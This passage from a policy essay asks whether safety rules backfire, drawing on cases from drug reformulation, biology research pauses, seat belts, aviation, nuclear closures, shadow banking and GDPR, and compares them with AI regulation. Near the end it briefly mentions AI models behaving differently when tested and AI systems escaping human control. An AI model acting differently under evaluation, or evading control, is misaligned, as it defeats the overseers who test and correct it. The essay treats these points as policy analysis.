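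The 1976 rules met more resistance because by then several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and destroyed the material when they realised the problem would come out. A Harvard team needed a maximum-security laboratory to work with the human gene, so in 1978 they flew to Porton Down, a British defence research site that had one. Genentech, which won the race, assembled the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and the rules treated this method more leniently.

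Displacement here moved work to safer places and methods. The Harvard researchers went abroad to comply, and Genentech's synthetic gene avoided the hazard that worried regulators. In the break-even calculation, *k* was below 1.

Pauses on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more transmissible or more deadly, have been messier. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to work on making bird flu spread between mammals, but it lasted about a year. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding gain-of-function research on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. This pause initially affected 21 projects. The NIH later let about half of them continue, and in December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

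That pause covered only federal money. The government asked privately funded scientists to join but couldn't require them to, and foreign laboratories with other funders could continue. Officials and grant holders also disagreed about which experiments the pause covered. The best-known dispute is over an American grant that funded bat coronavirus research in Wuhan. The NIH decided in 2016 that the pause didn't apply to the experiments, and critics have attacked that decision ever since. The grant began some months before the pause, so the pause can't be why the work was done in China. Nobody seems to have counted how many projects moved abroad or to private funding after 2014, although grant records and publications would be a reasonable place to start.

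### When people evade a ban

The outcome of a ban depends partly on how strong demand is. A molecular biologist in 1974 could work on something else for a few months, but a person addicted to opioids can't wait for a safety review. Even when demand is strong, a ban can reduce use at first. Millions of Americans broke the law to drink alcohol, yet on Miron and Zwiebel's figures drinking initially fell by more than two-thirds. Suppliers needed several years to rebuild the market, so early results can make a ban look more effective than it is. If Powell and Pacula are right, the early results for OxyContin missed much of the harm.

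The available substitute affects both how many people abandon a restricted product and how much danger they then face. Heroin was the worst kind of substitute because it was similar enough to OxyContin to attract its users and considerably more likely to kill them. Genentech's synthetic gene attracted scientists just as effectively and was safer than what it replaced. Anyone trying to predict whether a ban will backfire should first ask what its targets would use instead and how dangerous that is. The comparison between states with more and less heroin suggests that regulators can sometimes know this in advance.

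Forbidden work is easier to detect when it requires more unusual equipment, which is also why the size of a hidden AI project matters so much. Inspectors can look for this equipment, but they can't control how much of it the work requires. Under both treaties, some of the most important discoveries came from people, including Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, and an Iranian opposition group that in 2002 revealed a uranium enrichment plant unknown to the public.

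Of these factors, lawmakers control coverage most directly and get it wrong most often. Generic oxycodone stayed on sale after OxyContin was reformulated. Dry counties bordered counties that sold alcohol, age-check laws affected only the sites willing to comply, and the gain-of-function pause depended on who funded the research rather than which virus it involved. Lawmakers can't always widen coverage. Louisiana can't easily punish a website run from Prague, and a treaty binds only the countries that sign it.

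People evaded nearly all of these rules to some extent, but in most cases this weakened the rule without making the world more dangerous. In the plausible exceptions, people also ended up using something less safe than what the rule restricted. Heroin was deadlier than the pills, federal policy made bootleg alcohol more poisonous, and the export rules required weak encryption in products that people kept using for twenty years.

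## Safety standards in other industries, and how far the comparisons fit AI

Most AI laws now in force let companies build and sell AI as long as they test it, document it or report what goes wrong, and forbid very little. Carmakers, airlines, power companies and banks have worked under similar rules for decades, long enough for researchers to measure some of the side effects of those rules.

### Seat belts

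In the mid to late 1960s the American government required carmakers to fit safety features. These included seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t*. The economist Sam Peltzman compared road deaths after the change with the number expected from earlier trends and economic conditions. He concluded in a 1975 paper that safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

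Peltzman's explanation was risk compensation, the idea that protected people take more risks. A driver who feels safe goes faster or pays less attention. Fewer people inside cars die in each crash, but there are more crashes, and more pedestrians and cyclists die. A safety standard could shift harm from the people who buy a product to strangers.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited other studies in which the rules had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some risk compensation, but the direct benefit of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation.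 According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most tests have found at least some compensation, but they used aggregate figures, which make it hard to separate a rule's effect from everything else that changed.

Later laws requiring people to wear seat belts offered a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav followed every state from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison of belt use and deaths can make belts look harmful. To avoid this, they used only the changes in belt use that the laws explained. They then looked separately at deaths among people outside cars, whom belts can affect only by changing how people drive.

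Seat belt use clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no significant effect on deaths outside them. Raising use from 68 to 90 percent would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, far fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. Risk compensation could explain part of that gap. So could the tendency of cautious people, who are less likely to crash anyway, to obey a belt law first.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. They found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent. Their main models again showed no effect on deaths among people outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed a significant rise in those deaths after states strengthened enforcement.

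Even so, a belt law would backfire only if it caused a very large rise in deaths outside cars. During the period Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 people inside cars and 5,000 outside them died each year. Cutting deaths inside cars by 5 percent would save 1,750 lives a year, so deaths outside cars would have to rise by 35 percent to cancel the benefit.

That margin exists because most people who die in traffic are people the belt protects. If the numbers were reversed, a 5 percent cut in deaths inside cars would save 250 people, and a 0.7 percent rise in deaths outside them would cancel that gain. An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who weren't using the system, so even a little extra carelessness by developers or users could outweigh the benefit of a rule that protects only customers.

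### Airliners

Commercial aviation has strict safety rules and an outstanding safety record. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) reports that about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. That is a 39-fold improvement, even though the later period includes both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

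Nobody can say how much of the improvement in airline safety is due to regulation. Engines, radar and pilot training improved over the same decades, airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes, and there is no unregulated airline industry to compare against. Flying is much more dangerous in countries with weak oversight, but those countries also tend to have older equipment and less money.

Commercial aviation's record shows that a strictly regulated, concentrated industry can be safe. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners. Certification makes competing with them more expensive, but designing a new airliner and building the factories for it would cost billions of dollars anyway.

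In 1978 Congress let airlines compete on fares and routes but kept the safety rules, and accident rates continued to fall. In a 1990 study, however, the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, mainly among smaller carriers. This effect of financial pressure resembles the race models, except that the safety rules limited how far airlines could cut corners.

American parents may hold a child under two on their lap during a flight. Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) estimated that requiring child seats would save about 0.4 lives a year. But parents would often have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead, which is far more dangerous. The break-even share was about 5 to 10 percent of families. If more than that switched to cars, the rule would cause more child deaths than it prevented. In 2005, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided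 against requiring the seats for this reason.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA lacks the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the certification. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX describes how this failed at Boeing. A few dozen FAA officials oversaw around 1,500 employees in the company's certification unit. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the employees who responded reported signs of undue pressure.

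Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, and added software called MCAS to compensate. A faulty reading from a single sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

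Part of the problem came from a rule that let pilots who already flew the 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training if the two aircraft were similar enough. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed that training. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant, and it left the software out of the pilots' manual.

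The training rule didn't backfire in the full sense, because airlines might have trained their pilots even less without it. But it rewarded Boeing for presenting a new hazard as a minor change. An AI law could create the same incentive if it required thorough tests for a new model and few for an update.

The crashes are a warning about delegating oversight, including to the outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies. Unlike Boeing's certifiers, they wouldn't be company employees, but Karpf's doubts about their independence would still apply. The FAA's own judgement also failed when it let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, even though its analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did. A country that relies on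 another's safety approval loses that independent check.

### Nuclear power and coal smoke

Stricter nuclear safety has sometimes harmed public health by increasing the use of coal. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American inspectors became much tougher. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini, 2014) examines what happened when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, shut two nuclear plants in 1985.

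The inspectors had good reasons for concern. They had found 652 violations at the Browns Ferry plant in four years. At the other plant, Sequoyah, an independent review suggested that operators might not be able to shut the reactors down safely in an accident.

Coal stations replaced the lost electricity almost unit for unit, and the air around them became dirtier. Severnini compared births near coal stations that greatly increased their output with births near stations that hardly changed. Average birth weight fell by about 134 grams in the most polluted counties, with no significant effect in less polluted ones. Low birth weight is a sign of poorer health, but Severnini didn't count deaths or estimate how many lives the shutdown might have saved by preventing an accident.

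Researchers have estimated the deaths from Germany's closure of ten of its seventeen reactors between 2011 and 2017, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. The closures were closer to a ban than to a safety standard, but they show the same substitution on a larger scale. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power stations to predict what each would have produced if the reactors had stayed open.

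The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied 28.5 terawatt-hours of the replacement, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. Jarvis and colleagues estimated from the power stations' reported emissions that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. Their other method used air-quality monitors and counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. The resulting estimate of the monetary cost of the deaths was about half as high, which implies roughly 540 deaths a year.

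The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, lowered the estimated total cost from $12 billion a year to between €3 billion and €8 billion, but the main conclusion did not change. Using data up to 2019, Deschenes (2022) reports in *Out of phase* that coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

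The harm from Germany's reactor closures appears only in comparison with a Germany that kept its reactors and burned less coal. German coal output stayed roughly level between 2010 and 2017, so comparing coal use before and after the closures would show no harm.

Suppose a serious nuclear accident would kill 10,000 people. For Germany's phase-out to save lives overall, the closed reactors would have had to cause such an accident about every nine years on the higher estimate of pollution deaths, or about every eighteen years on the lower one. The phase-out is therefore one of the clearest cases of backfire, at least for deaths during the years studied. It looks so bad because the substitute was so dangerous. The higher estimate amounts to 21 deaths per terawatt-hour of lost nuclear power, while Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimate around 0.07 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear power itself.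 That makes *k* about 300, and the break-even share at most a third of one percent.

In Japan the harm came from expensive electricity. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that replacing nuclear power with imported fuel raised prices by up to 38 percent in some regions. People used less heating, and more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell and colleagues estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities from 2011 to 2014, and over 4,500 if the same pattern held nationwide.

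They compare this with a projected 130 deaths from the accident's radiation. That comparison understates the accident's toll because it leaves out deaths from the evacuation. Japanese officials attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the disaster's aftermath, many of them among elderly evacuees. The shutdown was also meant to prevent future accidents, and the toll of the last one doesn't show how likely those were.

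Severnini points out that this trade-off might disappear if regulators also limited pollution from coal stations. The equivalent in AI would be to check what customers would switch to if a rule removed a closed model, and whether any rule covered the replacement.

### Mortgages outside the banks

American mortgage lending is the best-measured case of business moving from closely regulated firms to less regulated ones. Shadow banks lend without taking deposits, so many banking rules don't apply to them. Their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, as regulators tightened the rules after the financial crisis.

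Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, asked how much of this growth the rules had caused. They studied four increases in the burden on banks, including higher capital requirements and a change of supervisor for some lenders. Each affected some places more than others, depending on which banks operated there. Banks cut back most where the new burdens were heaviest, and shadow banks partly took their place. Using a model of the whole market, they attribute about 60 percent of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30 percent to better technology. An earlier version gave 55 and 35 percent, according to Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’*, so the split depends somewhat on the model.

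Mortgage lending continued to shift away from banks. By 2022 lenders other than banks made about two-thirds of American mortgages, up from a low of 39 percent, according to RegReport's *Report cites vulnerabilities in nonbank mortgage servicing sector* (2024), which summarises a federal council's findings. They also owned the rights to collect payments on 54 percent of mortgage balances, up from 4 percent.

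This displacement didn't concentrate the industry. No lender made more than 7.4 percent of home loans in 2023, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nonbank mortgage companies pose financial stability risks, Yellen says*. With shares that small, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index can't exceed 740, far below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Whether it made the financial system more dangerous is still uncertain. GAO, the American government's audit office, reports that these lenders have thinner reserves than banks and depend on short-term funding that they may lose in a recession. It warns that the failure of a large one could disrupt mortgage lending and leave the government with losses. But a failing shadow bank has no depositors to panic, and the banks that gave up the business may now be safer. A severe housing crash would test this. Until one happens, the evidence shows how much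 lending moved but is of little use for estimating *k*.

There was also a limit to how much lending could move to shadow banks. Buchak and colleagues show in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (2018) that shadow banks easily replace banks in making loans they can sell on, but not loans a lender has to keep on its own books. Those loans need a large balance sheet, which is scarce. A shortage of chips limits AI developers in a similar way, and a rule is less likely to displace work that needs something only the regulated firms have.

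### Privacy rules and small suppliers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the closest precedent for European AI law. It restricts how organisations use personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. It applies to small firms, with a few exemptions.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. These suppliers often receive data about a site's visitors. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer of them. Small suppliers lost the most business, and the market's concentration index rose by 17 percent, largely because Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest.

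Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018. Websites may have dropped suppliers in a panic and restored them when large fines didn't follow. The concentration lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found larger effects on apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a study of 4.1 million apps on Google's Android store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. They used a model of the app market to estimate that the value users got from apps would eventually fall by about a third. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so halving their number also removes some that would have become hits.

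The app study isolates the law's effect less well than the website study does. Most apps were available in Europe, so there was no large group of similar apps unaffected by the law, and Google was changing its store policies around the same time.

Both studies support the worry about concentration and lost competition, but they don't show that GDPR made privacy worse. When a website shares data with fewer suppliers, fewer companies can leak or misuse it, though more of the data may end up with Google. Whether people see this as an improvement depends on whether they worry more about careless small firms or a few powerful ones, and they disagree about AI licensing for the same reason.

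GDPR is a better guide to how regulation would affect small AI companies than frontier developers. Many apps earn so little that a few days of legal work is enough to make their developers quit. California's revenue threshold avoids this problem, but the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems will reach smaller firms, and their effect may be more like GDPR's effect on apps.

### How AI compares

The table below compares AI with these industries and with other technologies that have been banned or restricted. The entries are rough judgements, and several are debatable. AI has two rows because training a frontier model and modifying an open-weight one have little in common.

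| Activity | Visible to regulators? | Cost of entry | Likely substitute | Who bears the harm | Enough failures to learn from? | Agreement on what "safe" means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | yes | low | few | mostly people in cars | yes | high |
| Airliners | yes | very high | driving | mostly passengers | yes | high |
| Nuclear power | yes | very high | coal, gas | the public | few serious ones | partial |
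| Mortgage lending | yes | medium | shadow banks | borrowers, taxpayers | few serious ones | partial |
| Personal data online | partly | low | larger suppliers | users | yes, but often hidden | low |
| OxyContin misuse | partly | low | generic pills, heroin | mostly users | yes | high |
| Alcohol | partly | low | bootleg liquor | drinkers, families | yes | partial |
| Pornography sites | yes | low | foreign sites | viewers, people filmed | often hidden | low |
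| Biological weapons | barely | medium | other weapons | outsiders | very few | high |
| Nuclear weapons | partly | very high | allies' protection | outsiders | very few | partial |
| Exported encryption | yes | low | foreign products | users everywhere | hidden for years | low |
| Risky biology research | partly | medium | other methods or laboratories | staff, the public | very few | low at first |
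| Training frontier AI | sites yes, purpose no | very high but falling | older, foreign or open-weight models | mostly outsiders | small ones only | low |
| Modifying open-weight AI | barely | low | another open-weight model | users and outsiders | small ones only | low |

For the two weapons, "safe" means keeping to the treaty. Agreement is only partial on nuclear weapons because that treaty exempts five countries.

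No other industry in the table matches frontier AI in every respect. Frontier AI resembles airliners or nuclear power in its high cost of entry and visible sites. Its worst harms would fall on outsiders, as with a laboratory leak, and people disagree about how to prevent them, as biologists did in 1974. Modifying open-weight AI is closer to the cheap activities people can do at home.

The column on substitutes probably matters most for backfire. The substitute for a forbidden frontier model could be an older model, which might be harmless, or a rival's model with weaker safeguards. Which substitute people use depends on the rule, so AI as a whole has no single *k*.

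### AI and aviation

Supporters of AI regulation often point to aviation, and the comparison fits in some important ways. In both industries, a few large companies build very expensive products at sites that regulators can find. An airliner without certification from a major country has few buyers, so a manufacturer gains little by moving somewhere with weaker rules. An AI company that lost its American and European customers would also lose much of its revenue. Regulation should therefore push little AI development to other countries, as long as it covers what companies sell in a country and not just what they build there.

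Aviation regulation also began before there was agreement about what was safe. When Congress passed its first aviation safety law in 1926, flying was dangerous and engineers were still learning why aircraft failed. Much of the industry wanted federal rules because people who were afraid to fly wouldn't buy tickets. Many later standards came from investigations of particular crashes. Since 1976 pilots have also been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which lets others learn from errors that hurt nobody. If the comparison holds, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was AI's equivalent of an early crash, and the sensible response is to investigate such events and improve the rules.

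The best argument against comparing AI to aviation is that aviation became safe by learning from crashes, while an AI system that escaped human control might not leave anyone the chance to correct its design. Each crash killed the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, but investigators could study the wreckage and help make thousands of other aircraft safer. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX within five months revealed a fault, and regulators grounded the entire fleet.

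Aviation engineers also have a specific target of less than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and they can estimate the odds by testing parts and applying well-understood physics. Nobody can make such a calculation for a frontier model, which helps explain why estimates of the risk differ so widely. Unlike a wing, an AI model sometimes behaves differently because it is being tested. Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX took about five years, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before a process of that length finished.

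This disagreement about safety could make a rule harmful. Whichever group won a political fight might write its theory into law, and companies would still have to follow that theory after researchers had abandoned it.

The comparison with aviation seems sound for everyday failures, such as faulty medical software, because these will be common enough to study and customers will want fewer of them. It is much weaker for loss of human control, and certifying a frontier model as safe would mean little today. But waiting for accidents is also riskier when a danger allows no second attempt, so the weakness of the comparison doesn't justify leaving the industry alone. It is a reason to prefer rules that are useful before anyone knows what "safe" means, such as independent investigation of incidents, confidential reporting and access for inspectors. If those rules turned out to rest on a mistaken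 theory, lawmakers could change them without having certified anything dangerous.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

Two or three of the dozen cases in the table backfired, but we can't use that share to estimate the chance that an AI rule would. Every case is there because people had already studied it or argued about it, and people are more likely to study a rule that seems to have gone wrong.

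Suppose a country has 1,000 safety rules, of which 50 backfire. If half of those become famous, but only 2 percent of the other rules do, the famous cases will be 25 failures and 19 successes. Someone who relied on them would estimate that 57 percent of rules backfire, when the true rate is 5 percent. Famous cases can also understate the rate, because a harm that nobody measures never becomes a case.

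Even well-studied cases are hard to count. The verdict on OxyContin's reformulation depends on how many years one includes. Germany's nuclear closures look harmful if one counts deaths from pollution, but someone who gives great weight to the risk of a rare disaster could disagree. GDPR could count as one case or several, depending on whether one separates its effects on websites, apps and everything else.

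To estimate how often rules backfire, researchers would have to draw rules at random from an official register, including those nobody finds interesting, and decide in advance what harm to measure and for how long. Even then, the estimate would apply only to the average rule. Most rules on the register would cover things like ladders, food labels and boilers, where the substitutes are familiar and the failures are frequent and small.
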